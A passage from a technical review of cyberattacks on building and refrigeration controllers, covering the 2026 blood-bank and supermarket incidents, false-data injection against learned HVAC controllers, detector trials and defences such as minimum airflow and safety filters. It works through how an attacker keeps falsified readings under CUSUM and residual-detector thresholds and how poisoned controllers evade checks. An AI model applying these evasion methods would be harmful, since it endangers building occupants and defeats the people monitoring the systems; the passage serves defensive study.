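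In one night, intruders changed the settings of cold rooms at three sites of the French Blood Establishment, which collects and distributes blood in France. They got in through Coolworld, a refrigeration supplier. The rooms held donor samples and frozen plasma, some of it for transfusion. Clubic's *Des hackers de la honte ont réglé des chambres de l'Établissement français* reports that alarms went off and an on-call technician saw the temperatures rising. Staff regained control of some units, shut down others and moved their contents. They lost no blood products, and a senior manager credited monitoring systems that did not depend on the supplier, according to Boursorama's *Des chambres froides de l'Établissement français du sang victimes d'une cyberattaque*.

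### Settings and temperatures

News reports often confuse the temperature an intruder set with the temperature a room reached. Infosecurity Magazine, for instance, says the blood bank's cold rooms were turned to a boiling 110 °C, but that was only the setpoint. The plasma could hardly have survived if the rooms had become that hot.

| Site | Setting sent | Temperature reported | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
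| Store near Bordeaux, October | 150 °C instead of −22 °C | Not given | Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* |
| Gradignan, October | Not given for this store | 50 °C in a cold room | ITPro |
| Normandy store, October | Not given | 40 °C in freezers, 70 °C at a cold-room ventilator | The Business Times |
| Ice cream aisle, October | 50 °C, the figure given for the attack in general | 26 °C | Entrevue |
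| Selver store, November | 50 °C | Not given | KJZZ |
| Unnamed site, November | 110 and 150 °C | Unknown | Help Net Security |
| French blood banks, November | 110 °C instead of −30 °C | Rising, but highest value unknown | Clubic |

Gradignan is a suburb of Bordeaux, so the top two rows may describe the same store. The sprinklers there are good evidence of real heat because they respond to the surrounding air, not to a setpoint. The highest temperature in the reports is 80 °C, which Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack* attributes to *Le Monde*. A sensor near a defrost heater can get much hotter than the food, so that figure may not describe a whole freezer.

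A cold room's defrost heaters can make it far hotter than ordinary room heating could. An equivalent attack on an office would probably heat it less. If an intruder set a thermostat to 110 °C, the radiators would run at full output, but in most buildings heat loss through the walls would stop the temperature rising long before the air neared boiling. The room could still become unpleasant within hours, and dangerous for a frail person who could not leave.

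### Who did it

Investigators have the most evidence about the Israeli food plant. Omri Segev Moyal, whose company Profero responded to the attack, is confident that the attackers were Iranian military hackers calling themselves Cyber Isnaad Front. He cites traces they left and their own claims. Two former US officials told NPR that some evidence about the military stores also pointed to Iran, though investigators did not have high confidence in it.

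Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed responsibility for the European supermarket attacks on 4 November. They published what they said were stolen passwords, but some experts doubt that the attackers needed any. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne told NPR that Russian involvement was a credible hypothesis but that evidence connecting it to these incidents was lacking. He added that such groups sometimes claim attacks they did not carry out. Investigators have not established a link between the supermarket and blood bank incidents. Ransom-ISAC points out that similar settings are weak evidence of a link, because anyone with administrator access could make the same changes.

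Some intruders use hijacked refrigeration controllers for purposes unrelated to refrigeration. SecurityScorecard, another security company, found three hijacked controllers among nine internet addresses that were sending spam, Help Net Security reports. Another, in Trinidad and Tobago, appeared to be relaying other people's internet traffic. These controllers are small computers that security staff seldom watch, so an intruder could use one for months without changing a temperature. SecurityScorecard has low to medium overall confidence in these findings.

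Five US agencies issued a joint warning on 5 November about intruders who change settings remotely and force equipment into continuous heating and defrosting. Possible results include fire and unsafe food or medicine. CBS News' *Federal agencies warn organizations about potential cyberattacks on industrial refrigerators* notes that the agencies did not specify whether anyone had attacked systems in the United States. Their main advice was to take controllers off the internet. Many French operators had already done so. The number of Danfoss panels that Censys could reach in France fell by 71% in the three days after the October attack, compared with 17% outside France.

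### Did anyone forge a reading?

Reports of these attacks describe changed setpoints, defrost schedules, safety limits and passwords, but no forged sensor readings. They mention only conventional controllers, so they provide no direct evidence about attacks on learned ones. A learned controller that sends setpoints through a BMS would still be vulnerable to an intruder who could overwrite them.

Operators could still see the true temperatures in at least some places, including the blood banks. In the French supermarkets, investigators' early findings suggested that the intruders had hidden the effects by disabling alarms, according to Enikos' *Ποιοι και γιατί χάκαραν τα ψυγεία των σούπερ μάρκετ στη Γαλλία*, which draws on reporting by the *Guardian*. But this can't have worked everywhere, since the Normandy manager received a warning. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting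 refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026) reports that the US agencies also warned of a "denial-of-view condition", in which staff cannot see current temperatures. The agencies presented it as something an attacker could cause, without saying where it had happened.

Claroty's researchers forged temperature readings on such equipment in a laboratory test. They connected two Copeland controllers and made one display any temperature they chose between −50 and 110 °C, according to Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities*. In a separate test, they switched off the cooling fans while the display continued to show the true temperature. Food & Drink Business says stock could spoil while the screen showed normal readings. An attacker would have to combine the two effects to do this, and Refindustry describes them only in separate tests. Infosecurity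 Magazine attributes a similar demonstration to Danfoss equipment, but Refindustry mentions only Copeland's. Copeland has since fixed the flaws.

Intruders have altered what operators see in other kinds of infrastructure. According to Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that hackers linked to Iran had manipulated data on operators' screens at several kinds of US facility. A US government fact sheet published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime reporting centre, describes intruders modifying the gauges that monitor fuel tanks. This case is closer to sensor falsification because the gauges are measuring equipment, although changing a gauge's configuration doesn't necessarily change its readings.

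### Why bother with a false reading?

The incidents of 2026 cast serious doubt on whether attackers would bother to go through a building's sensors. Someone who can change a setpoint doesn't need a model of the room, a copy of the neural network or a set of false readings that agree with one another. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the French security firm Synacktiv, said that a 15-year-old could have carried out the supermarket attack, according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. A changed setting also stays in place after the intruder disconnects, while a false reading usually lasts only as long as something keeps producing it.

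Direct changes can be subtle, too. In the classroom described earlier, changing one number, the CO2 setpoint, from 1,000 to 1,300 ppm would cut the outdoor air by a third, exactly as a sensor reading 300 ppm low would.

An operator who remembers the correct setpoint can spot the setpoint change, because the screen shows 1,300 ppm for both the setpoint and the reading. With the false sensor, the screen shows 1,000 ppm for both. MeriTalk reports that Ireland's cybersecurity centre advised organisations to check their refrigeration equipment for unauthorised changes to temperature settings, defrost schedules and alarms. That kind of check would find the altered setpoint but not the false reading.

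Staff at the blood banks saved the plasma because they saw the temperatures rise. If the intruders had also made every display show −30 °C, the staff might have found out too late. But the blood service had monitoring that was independent of the supplier, so the intruders would have had to know about that monitoring and falsify it too.

How much an attacker gains from hiding depends on how long the harm takes. Frozen food spoils overnight, so the supermarket intruders needed to go unnoticed for only a few hours, and muting the alarms could be enough. Dangerous heat or cold in an occupied building usually takes much longer to develop, and people can feel it even if the display is forged. Stale air is easier to hide, because people may blame a headache or drowsiness on a long meeting.

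Some attackers cannot change the settings. An office worker beside the thermostat has no password, and a supplier of training data may never have access to the building's live controls. They can influence the controller only by falsifying data, though the office worker can affect too little of the building to carry out a large attack.

An intruder who wants fast, visible damage will therefore probably change the settings, as those in 2026 did. False readings are more useful for slowly wasting energy or reducing fresh air without anyone noticing. Incident records are poor evidence of how often that happens, because a successful attack would look like a badly calibrated sensor, and the maintenance team would probably replace the sensor without telling security.

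### Intruders with AI tools

Attackers used to need some knowledge of how building equipment worked, but that is less of an obstacle now. KJZZ reports that people who respond to cyberattacks told NPR in November they were seeing a "massive spike" in attacks carried out at least partly by AI agents. AI tools find flaws faster and help intruders understand unfamiliar machines, including the physics of the processes those machines control.

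Moyal described a possible example of this at the Israeli plant. He said the intruders began with simple changes and very quickly learned how the system's settings worked. They then tried one configuration after another, faster than he thought a human could, until the compressors failed. He told NPR that AI was partly responsible for the growing sophistication of such attacks.

Speed alone is weak evidence of AI. At the supermarket near Bordeaux, a technician saw several settings change every second, which suggested automation, but an ordinary script could do the same. The quick learning that Moyal described is stronger evidence, because a fixed script does not adapt to an unfamiliar controller. But his account is one responder's interpretation of the traces left after an attack. The responders' reports of a spike also don't show how much of it involves buildings or how much money and time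 the tools save.

Many attacks that involve AI are still neither new nor stealthy, according to the same NPR report. Basic weaknesses, such as factory passwords and controllers open to the internet, existed before AI, but AI lets more people exploit them, and officials expect more attempts. Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in November that an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents was a real prospect in the coming months. He named heating and refrigeration controls among the possible targets, according to TechRadar's *Cyberattaque contre l'Établissement français du sang* (2026).

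Easier access to expertise could also make false readings more practical. The stealthy attacks described by Haque and colleagues require knowing how each room responds to people and airflow. An AI agent with access to BMS records might work this out much faster than a human intruder, but it would still have to find out which checks the building runs.

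## Trials of attack detection

Some attack detectors use physics to predict what a sensor should read next, while others learn from past records how a building's readings normally vary together. Researchers have tested both kinds, mostly in simulation and mostly with false readings not designed to evade the detector.

### Adding up small errors

A physics-based detector predicts the next reading from a model, such as the CO2 balance, and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is called the residual. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compare two ways of deciding when residuals justify an alarm. Both start from a scaled error, which for one sensor is

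z = (r/σ)²

where r is the residual and σ is its typical size when the sensor is honest. The chi-squared test raises an alarm whenever a single z exceeds a limit. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + z_k − b)

Here k is the index of the check, and b is a fixed amount subtracted at each check. The rule raises an alarm when the total S_k exceeds a threshold τ, then resets the total to zero. For an uncompromised sensor, z averages 1, so b must be greater than 1 to keep the total from climbing until it causes a false alarm. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays detection.

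Suppose a detector in the classroom predicts CO2 every 15 minutes from the headcount and the measured airflow, with a typical error of 50 ppm. With b = 2 and τ = 10, fewer than 1% of checks give a false alarm if the errors are random. An intruder on the network then replaces the CO2 readings with false ones that fall 5 ppm further below the prediction at each check.

| Hours since the start | Gap below prediction (ppm) | z | Running total S |
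|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 70 | 1.96 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 2.56 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 100 | 4.00 | 6.55 |
| 5.5 | 110 | 4.84 | 11.80 (alarm) |

A chi-squared test with a 1% false-alarm rate would not react until the gap passed 129 ppm, an hour later.

The difference matters more if the intruder stops in time to avoid an alarm. A constant gap of 128 ppm would pass the chi-squared test indefinitely, but CUSUM limits a permanent gap to about 70 ppm, because anything larger makes the total grow until it triggers an alarm. A sensor reading 128 ppm low cuts the classroom's outdoor air by 18%, compared with 11% for one reading 70 ppm low. Murguia and Ruths call attacks that stay under the limit zero-alarm attacks, and used them to compare the two tests on a simulated chemical reactor.

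The prediction in this example doesn't depend on the CO2 sensor, but many detectors, including the ones Murguia and Ruths analyse, use a Kalman filter, which corrects its estimate after every reading. Repeated false readings therefore gradually shift the estimate toward the false value. Suppose a disturbance to a room's temperature fades by 2% between checks and the filter corrects its estimate by a fifth of each residual. A constant sensor error of 1 °C would eventually leave a residual of 0.09 °C, which neither test is likely to detect.

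Residual tests also fail when all the false readings fit the physics. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows this for power grids. It attributes the failure to the physical relations between the measurements, so the tests fail even if the attacker lacks a detailed model of the grid. The false headcounts and CO2 readings that BIoTA found fit the physics of a building in the same way.

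A detector can also work without a physical model. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, compare each new value with a weighted average of recent ones. They prove that their method rarely misses an attack above a certain strength. A drift of 5 ppm per check stays close to the recent average, so it could easily fall below that strength.

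### Learning what is normal

The best-documented trial of a learned detector for a whole building used a simulated three-floor office with 12 zones. In *Application of data-driven attack detection framework for secure operation in smart buildings*, Elnour, Meskin and colleagues (2021) trained the detector on four months of normal operation, using 50 variables such as temperatures, setpoints and control signals. The software compresses these into nine combined variables. An isolation forest then repeatedly splits the data at random values. An unusual set of readings takes far fewer splits to isolate than a normal one. The detector raises an alarm when at least 80% of the readings in a short window look unusual.

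The researchers simulated 16 attacks. Some changed setpoints, some froze or shifted a temperature reading, and others falsified control signals or slowed a pump. They left six out of the test because those attacks neither made occupants uncomfortable nor wasted much energy. On the other ten, 90% of the samples the detector flagged came from attacks (its precision), and it flagged 60% of the attack samples (its recall). Other methods had a different balance of precision and recall.

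| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest normal readings | 37% | 100% |
| One-class support vector machine | 98% | 17% |
| Isolation forest on raw data | 81% | 50% |
| Isolation forest on compressed data | 90% | 60% |
| Isolation forest with a neural network | 69% | 74% |

The chosen detector detected a changed chiller setpoint within 15 minutes but took about three hours to detect the slowed pump. These delays are uncertain because *HVAC system attack detection dataset* (Elnour, Meskin and colleagues, 2021), which describes the data, gives different start times for five of the 16 attacks, with differences of one to eight hours. The data include 21 temperature sensors but no CO2 sensor, so the trial did not test detection of attacks on ventilation readings.

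Khan, Aslam and colleagues (2022), in *A Proactive Attack Detection for Heating, Ventilation, and Air Conditioning (HVAC) System*, reached a recall of 99.96% on data from the same simulation. They trained their classifier on labelled examples of the attacks, while the isolation forest was trained only on normal operation. They balanced the data by generating artificial attack samples from real ones, apparently before they separated the training set from the test set. Some test samples may therefore have been near-copies of training samples. The result shows that software can recognise attacks it was trained on, which is much easier than detecting new ones.

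*Ensemble-based Efficient Anomaly Detection for Smart Building Control Systems* (Haque, Rahman and Shahriar, 2021) combined two detectors and tested them on data from the Pittsburgh office used for BIoTA. One is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests the readings are abnormal. The other is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data. When the two disagree, the system uses the result with the higher confidence.

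Alone, the support vector machine raised 190 false alarms on 3,666 untampered samples. The autoencoder raised none, but in the hardest test it missed 1,487 of 3,666 attacks. Together they raised 28 false alarms and missed at most two attacks in any test, giving an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 99.6%.

Detection may work less well in a real building. Haque and colleagues say they set aside a quarter of their attack-free samples for testing, which would be 3,089 of the 12,357 they describe, but they tested on 3,666. At least some of these test samples had therefore probably been in the training data, which would make false alarms look rarer than they are. The attacks may also have been easier to detect than their description suggests. In one example, the attacker falsifies the location of a single person, moving them from one zone to another, yet the airflow rises by 10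 to 55% in all four zones, including two where the headcount hasn't changed.

A newer detector also uses the connections between pieces of equipment. *Event-Triggered GAT-LSTM Framework for Attack Detection in Heating, Ventilation, and Air Conditioning* (Feng and Nekouei, 2025) represents a rooftop unit as a graph, with components such as the compressor as nodes and the connections between them as links. A small network on site first screens the readings and sends only the suspicious ones, about 15% of the total, for analysis. A graph attention network then learns which links matter most at a given moment, and a second network, designed for sequences, looks for patterns over seven time steps.

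This detector was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for simple thresholds. But its "attacks" were equipment faults from a public dataset, which Feng and Nekouei relabelled. The faults include too much or too little refrigerant, dirty coils, faulty dampers and biased temperature sensors. Only the biased sensors resemble a falsified reading, and none of the faults was designed to evade detection. The detector was also tested on the same kinds of fault it was trained on.

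None of these trials included an attacker who knew the trained detector. The attacker in the ensemble study came closest, by obeying the building's headcount and capacity rules, but did not plan around the two learned models. SHATTER and PEARL did plan around a learned detector, and still more than doubled the energy bill in one of the homes. The timing detector in the KNX study was tested against only one relay, which was not designed to imitate normal traffic. High scores in such trials are good evidence that a detector will notice careless intruders and broken equipment, but weak evidence that it will notice a patient attacker.

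### An interceptor who learns

*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) gives a proof about an attacker who sits between a system and its reinforcement learning controller. The attacker first listens to learn how the system responds, then feeds the controller false readings that follow this learned behaviour while steering the real system into a harmful state.

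The controller has no physical model with which to check the readings, but it does have its own expectations. For each state x and action u, it has learned a value Q(x, u), the total reward it expects from then on. After each step, the detector calculates

d = Q(x, u) − r − γV(x′)

where r is the reward just received, x′ is the next state and V(x′) is the value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If the controller has learned well and the readings are genuine, d averages close to zero over many visits to the same state and action. If an interceptor's imitation is slightly wrong, the average shifts.

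Rani and Franceschetti prove that their detector can guarantee to catch the attack without false alarms, with a probability that approaches certainty as it watches for longer, exactly when

Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

The term ε is an upper limit on the error in the controller's learned values. Φ is the smallest change, across all states and actions, that the interceptor's mistakes cause in the expected value of a step. With γ at 0.4 and ε at 0.1, Φ has to exceed 0.28, or 0.56 if the interceptor attacks only half the time.

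An interceptor who listens longer can produce a better imitation. The proof also shows that, whatever the detector, the controller's training time must grow at least in proportion to the listening time. An interceptor who listens for a year instead of a month would therefore force the controller to train on roughly 12 times as much data.

These results assume that the system has a fixed, finite set of states and that its behaviour doesn't change, and that the controller learned from genuine readings. They guarantee eventual detection but put no limit on how long it takes. The condition is also strict. If the interceptor's imitation is perfect for just one combination of state and action, Φ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds, even if its mistakes elsewhere are obvious.

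The test system was a random walk along 11 positions, with γ at 0.4. A building controller usually has to plan further ahead, which requires a γ closer to 1, and the training time in the proof grows with (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. At a γ of 0.99, that factor is over 400,000 times as large as at 0.4. The proof shows that an RL controller can in principle detect an interceptor without a model of the building, but a real building might never collect enough data to do it.

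### 192 false alarms a day

A building that checks each of its 200 zones every 15 minutes would make 19,200 checks a day. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would then raise 192 false alarms a day, or eight an hour. At the ensemble detector's rate of 28 in 3,666, there would be about 147 a day. Elnour and colleagues allowed their detector a rate of up to 5% on its training data, which would mean up to 960 a day. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require a rate of about 0.005%.

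Precision figures from trials hide this problem because attacks make up so much of the test data. In the 12-zone simulation, attacks filled about half of the log from which the researchers drew their test data. In the 200-zone building, an intruder who falsified one zone's data all day would affect only 96 checks. A detector with a recall of 60% would flag about 58 of them, but it would also raise about 191 false alarms in the other zones.

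Requiring two failed checks in a row would cut the 192 false alarms to about two a day only if errors were independent, which they rarely are. For example, a window opened at ten may still be open at noon. Counting alarms by zone works better. A zone that is not under attack would average about one false alarm a day, so the attacked zone, with 58, would stand out. Every zone with a faulty sensor would also stand out.

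### Honest sensors that are wrong

Faulty CO2 sensors are common. *CO2 Monitoring for Demand Controlled Ventilation in Commercial Buildings* (Fisk, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010), the largest field study, covered 208 sensors in 34 buildings and checked 90 of them at several known concentrations. At 760 ppm, 47% of sensors were wrong by more than 75 ppm, and at 1,010 ppm, 40% were. Some errors exceeded 300 ppm. *A Pilot study of the accuracy of CO2 sensors in commercial buildings*, an earlier survey of 44 sensors in nine buildings, also found some errors of hundreds of ppm.

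Sensor age explains only part of the error. Fisk and colleagues cite laboratory tests of 15 new sensor models in which many were wrong by more than 75 ppm and errors above 200 ppm were not unusual. In *Demand Controlled Ventilation and Classroom Ventilation*, Fisk, Mendell and colleagues (2012) concluded that the single-location sensors in wide use are often too inaccurate to control ventilation effectively. Sensors may have improved since these older studies, but Sartini and colleagues reported a large error in a commercial sensor in 2026.

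Errors of this size would cause frequent false alarms in the CUSUM detector described above. An uncompromised sensor with a constant error of 75 ppm would set it off every two or three hours. If 40% of the sensors in a 200-zone building were that inaccurate, there would be repeated false alarms in 80 zones. The operator could raise the threshold, which would let an attacker do more before being detected, or let the detector treat each sensor's usual error as normal. But a detector that keeps updating what it treats as normal would also adjust to an error that an attacker introduced slowly.

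Common sensor faults also help hide attacks, because a technician who found a sensor reading 300 ppm low would reasonably assume it was badly calibrated. Regular calibration therefore improves security, even if nobody is thinking about attacks, by making large errors rare enough to investigate.

Temperature sensors also fail. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, cite a finding that biased and drifting sensors account for over 25% of faults in the units that control airflow to each zone. The figure doesn't show what proportion of sensors are wrong at any given time.

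### Replacing a doubtful reading

A building has to keep running while somebody investigates an alarm, so fault-tolerant control replaces a doubtful reading with an estimate. In Xu and colleagues' system, one neural network predicts the indoor temperature from the last 20 sets of readings and control actions. A second network compares this prediction with the sensor's reading and selects the more plausible value. An RL controller uses that value to set the airflow.

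The researchers tested the system in simulated buildings in a California summer. At each one-minute step, every indoor sensor had some chance of reporting a random temperature between 10 and 40 °C. When that chance was 80%, the four zones of one building were outside the comfort range of 20 to 24.4 °C for 22 to 50% of the time under an ordinary RL controller, and for 2 to 9% under the fault-tolerant system. The fault-tolerant system's energy cost was 23% higher than with accurate readings. In a single-zone building, its energy cost was 5% higher than the ordinary controller's even when the sensors were accurate.

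These faults were easy to recognise, since a room's temperature does not jump from 22 to 38 °C in a minute. The longest lasted five minutes. An attacker who made the sensor read 1 °C high all day would be much harder to detect, because after 20 minutes every indoor temperature the predictor used would also be false, and the prediction might then agree with the false reading. The system could still be useful against intermittent interference, such as a brief radio attack on a thermostat.

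An estimate is safer if it comes from sensors the attacker hasn't reached. *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* describes virtual sensors that help identify a faulty real one. The test data contain supply-air temperature errors of 2 and 4 °C, which again are larger than a careful attacker might need. A controller could also estimate CO2 from headcount and airflow, but Xu and colleagues tested only temperature.

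### Checking sensors against one another

An operator can use the same calculation to find which other readings an attacker would have to change. In the classroom, a CO2 sensor reading 300 ppm low shows 1,000 ppm while only 142 litres of outdoor air enter each second. The CO2 balance gives 16 or 17 people for those values, but the door counter shows 25. The attacker has to falsify the headcount or the airflow too to remove the contradiction.

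The rules from BIoTA apply when an attacker changes the headcount. If a secure counter records the building's total, the attacker has to make the missing eight or nine people appear in another zone, with a matching CO2 reading.

The attacker could instead falsify the airflow reading and leave the occupant count unchanged. The false reading would be 215 litres a second, the flow that 25 people need. When it is 0 °C outside and the building has no heat recovery, warming that much air would take nearly 2 kW more than the room is using. A heat meter serving only that room could reveal the difference, but it would be too small to notice in the energy bill for 200 rooms. The same attack on 50 rooms would create a gap of more than 90 kW, so energy checks are better at exposing large attacks than small ones.

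Overnight readings can expose a faulty or falsified CO2 sensor without a second sensor. CO2 in an empty, well-ventilated room falls close to the outdoor level of about 420 ppm, so a sensor that still reads 300 ppm too low would show an impossible 120 ppm. An attacker can avoid detection by falsifying the readings only during the day, but an ordinary calibration error or a device left beside the sensor would show up by morning.

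All these checks must tolerate some ordinary errors. If the classroom's check accepted a 20% mismatch between the CO2 balance and the headcount, an attacker could make the CO2 sensor read 145 ppm low without altering anything else, which would cut the room's outdoor air by a fifth.

Cross-checks do little against an intruder in the building management system (BMS) who can change all the readings being compared from the same computer. Sending one of the readings to a separate system, with its own network connection and passwords, would force the intruder to break into that system as well.

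## Protections that work without detecting the attack

An attacker who knows a building's alarm thresholds can keep false readings just inside them, and better detectors may not change that. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and reports that detecting such inputs has turned out to be as hard as building a model that resists them. A building therefore also needs limits that hold even when its controller acts on a false reading.

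### A minimum supply of outdoor air

A fixed minimum airflow limits how stale a room can get, whatever the sensors report. With N people who each emit g litres of CO2 a second, a room that starts at a lower level can never rise above

C_out + N g/Q_min

where C_out is the outdoor concentration and Q_min is the minimum flow of outdoor air. No sensor reading appears in this expression, so the limit is the same whether the attacker heated a sensor, altered a message or poisoned the training data.

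The controller cut the outdoor air to 21 litres a second in the classroom falsely reported as empty. The table compares that with a minimum of 100 litres a second for the same 25 people, starting at 1,000 ppm. The infection risks are for two hours with one infectious person, as before.

| Result | 21 litres a second | 100 litres a second |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air per person (litres a second) | 0.8 | 4 |
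| CO2 after one hour (ppm) | 2,690 | 1,560 |
| CO2 after two hours (ppm) | 3,850 | 1,650 |
| Level at which CO2 settles (ppm) | 6,370 | 1,670 |
| Infection risk at 10 quanta an hour | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| Infection risk at 100 quanta an hour | 38% | 21% |
| Heat to warm this air from 0 to 21 °C (kW) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The higher minimum costs nothing while the room is full, because 25 people need 215 litres a second anyway. It costs money only when fewer than 12 people are in the room. In an empty room on a freezing day, it takes an extra 2 kW of heat. If the room is empty for five hours a day on 150 heating days, with an average outdoor temperature of 7 °C, the extra heat comes to about 1,000 kWh a year, or 250 kWh with a ventilation system that recovers three-quarters of it.

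A smaller minimum airflow gives much of the benefit. At 50 litres a second, CO2 in the full room would settle at 2,920 ppm, just below the level at which people in the ventilation experiments reported headaches. This would take a little over a third of the extra heat required by the 100-litre minimum.

The case for this measure rests on the CO2 balance rather than a trial against an attacker. How well it protects the building depends on where the minimum is enforced. An intruder could change a minimum stored in the BMS. A mechanical stop that keeps the damper partly open is safer because someone has to go to the damper to move the stop. If the controller enforces the minimum using measured airflow, a sensor that reads double the true flow would reduce an intended 100 litres a second to 50.

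Recirculated air can also leave a room with too little outdoor air, even when its damper is held open. Suppose a shared unit, like the one in the college building that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe, supplied a mix containing 20% outdoor air. A room damper held open at 100 litres a second would then deliver only 20 litres a second of outdoor air. The central outdoor-air damper therefore needs its own minimum, and the fan has to keep running.

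A maximum airflow likewise protects against readings that are too high. With a CO2 sensor reading 300 ppm high, the classroom's controller set a target of 446 litres a second. A cap of 250 would cut the wasted heat from nearly 6 kW to less than 1 kW and still supply enough air for 29 people. During a wildfire, though, staff may need to reduce airflow below the minimum to keep smoke out, so the minimum needs an override. An attacker could misuse the override, which is a reason to make it a switch in the plant room.

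### Limits on setpoints and speed

An engineer can restrict the setpoints that a learned controller may choose, for example to 19–25 °C. This guards against a poisoned controller, and also helps when an unpoisoned one computes a strange setpoint from false data. It doesn't protect against a false thermostat reading, because the setpoint stays within the limits.

Limits on settings could also have blocked the 110 °C setpoints of the 2026 refrigeration attacks, provided the intruders couldn't change the limits. At the Israeli food plant, they changed the safety limits too. According to MeriTalk, the US agencies' November warning advised operators to set safe operating limits and alerts for deviations, which is sound advice if intruders can't change those limits.

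The best evidence for limiting speed comes from a five-room simulation by Ge and colleagues. The attack caused much less valve wear under MPC than under PI control, probably because of a minimum interval between valve movements.

For ventilation, the limit should restrict decreases more than increases. A controller might increase the airflow at once but reduce it by at most 20 litres a second every five minutes. A false report of an empty room that lasted 15 minutes would then cut the classroom's supply from 215 to 155 litres a second, and getting down to 21 would take about 50 minutes. The drawback is that the room stays well ventilated for a while after every class leaves, which uses roughly 2 kWh of heat each time on a freezing day. If an attacker keeps the reading false all morning, the limit only delays the drop in airflow.

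### Alarms and cut-outs with their own sensors

Independent alarms have the strongest evidence of any measure here, because separate monitoring helped the French Blood Establishment save its plasma during a real attack. A separate sensor also limited the heating in the incubator tests.

An alarm is independent only if it has its own sensor, wiring and power, and can alert a person without going through the BMS. A cheap battery-powered thermometer with a loud alarm could be more independent than an expensive second sensor that reports to the same computer. In a care home, it would need both high and low temperature limits. A CO2 monitor with a display lets occupants check for stale air themselves and open a window.

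A cut-out goes further than an alarm and stops the equipment. That suits a heater, but stopping the cooling in a hot building could endanger frail occupants. Engineers have to decide for each piece of equipment whether off is the safe state.

### Going back to simple control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA in the US, recommends that any process run by AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends that operators set the thresholds for switching in advance. Operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment, includes building management systems.

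Switching to conventional control is easiest where the learned software only recommends setpoints, as in Luo and colleagues' cooling-plant trials, because the conventional loops underneath are still running. If an RL controller has replaced those loops entirely, someone has to keep a spare conventional loop tuned and ready.

But a simple controller that relies on the same false sensor will still supply the wrong amount of air. When the readings conflict, it is safer to ignore them and follow a fixed timetable that supplies the full 215 litres a second during school hours. An attacker could trigger this to waste energy, since an empty room would need about 5 kW more heat than at the 21-litre minimum, but wasting that heat is more tolerable than leaving 25 people short of air.

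CISA also advises keeping a person involved in decisions and limiting what AI can actively control without one. A person could realistically approve changes to the limits or a return to AI control after a fault, but not every action. The hotel system of Ali and colleagues, for example, makes a recommendation for each of 104 cooling units every five minutes, or nearly 30,000 a day. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. It suggests training them to check the software's output with other instruments and their own senses, which may be enough to detect stuffy air in a classroom.

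### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between an RL controller and the equipment. It uses a model to predict what the proposed action will do, and if the result would break a limit, it substitutes the closest action that won't. For airflow, the filter solves

minimise (Q − Q_RL)², subject to C_next ≤ C_max

where Q_RL is the airflow that the RL controller proposed, C_next is the predicted CO2 level at the next decision and C_max is the limit. Using the CO2 balance for the prediction gives the smallest airflow that the filter will accept:

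Q ≥ [G − V(C_max − C)/Δt]/(C − C_out)

Here C is the current reading, G is the rate at which the occupants emit CO2, V is the room's volume and Δt is the time between decisions.

Suppose the classroom is at 1,150 ppm, the limit is 1,200 and the filter acts every ten minutes. A poisoned controller proposes 21 litres a second. The filter calculates that the room needs at least 148 and raises the flow to that. The calculation doesn't depend on how the RL controller was trained, so the filter works even if the controller is badly corrupted.

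Suppose the CO2 sensor reads 300 ppm low. From the reading of 850 ppm, the filter calculates that 19 litres a second is enough, so it allows the 21. Ten minutes later the room is at almost 1,480 ppm but the sensor reads just under 1,180, so the filter's limit appears to have held. The filter will intervene at the next decision, but only to keep the reading below 1,200 ppm, which allows a true level of up to 1,500. If the attacker also falsifies the headcount to zero, G becomes zero and the filter requires no airflow.

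A designer can make the filter more cautious by treating every reading as 300 ppm too low. The filter would then require 148 litres a second under this attack, but 202 when an accurate sensor reads 1,150 ppm. A better solution is to give the filter a sensor that the RL controller doesn't use, or to combine the filter with a fixed minimum airflow.

Another way to guarantee a controller's behaviour is to prove it in advance. Vassilev and colleagues describe how SMT solvers, the programs that BIoTA used to search for attacks, can prove that small changes to a neural network's inputs won't change its output, but they report that these proofs become too slow for large networks. Building controllers often take only a few dozen inputs, so the method may suit them better than it suits image recognition. However, the proof covers only changes up to a chosen size, and a sensor that reads 300 ppm low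 could easily exceed it. Vassilev and colleagues also judge adversarial training to be one of the few defences that have held up, though it usually reduces accuracy, as it did for the home battery.

### Authenticated messages

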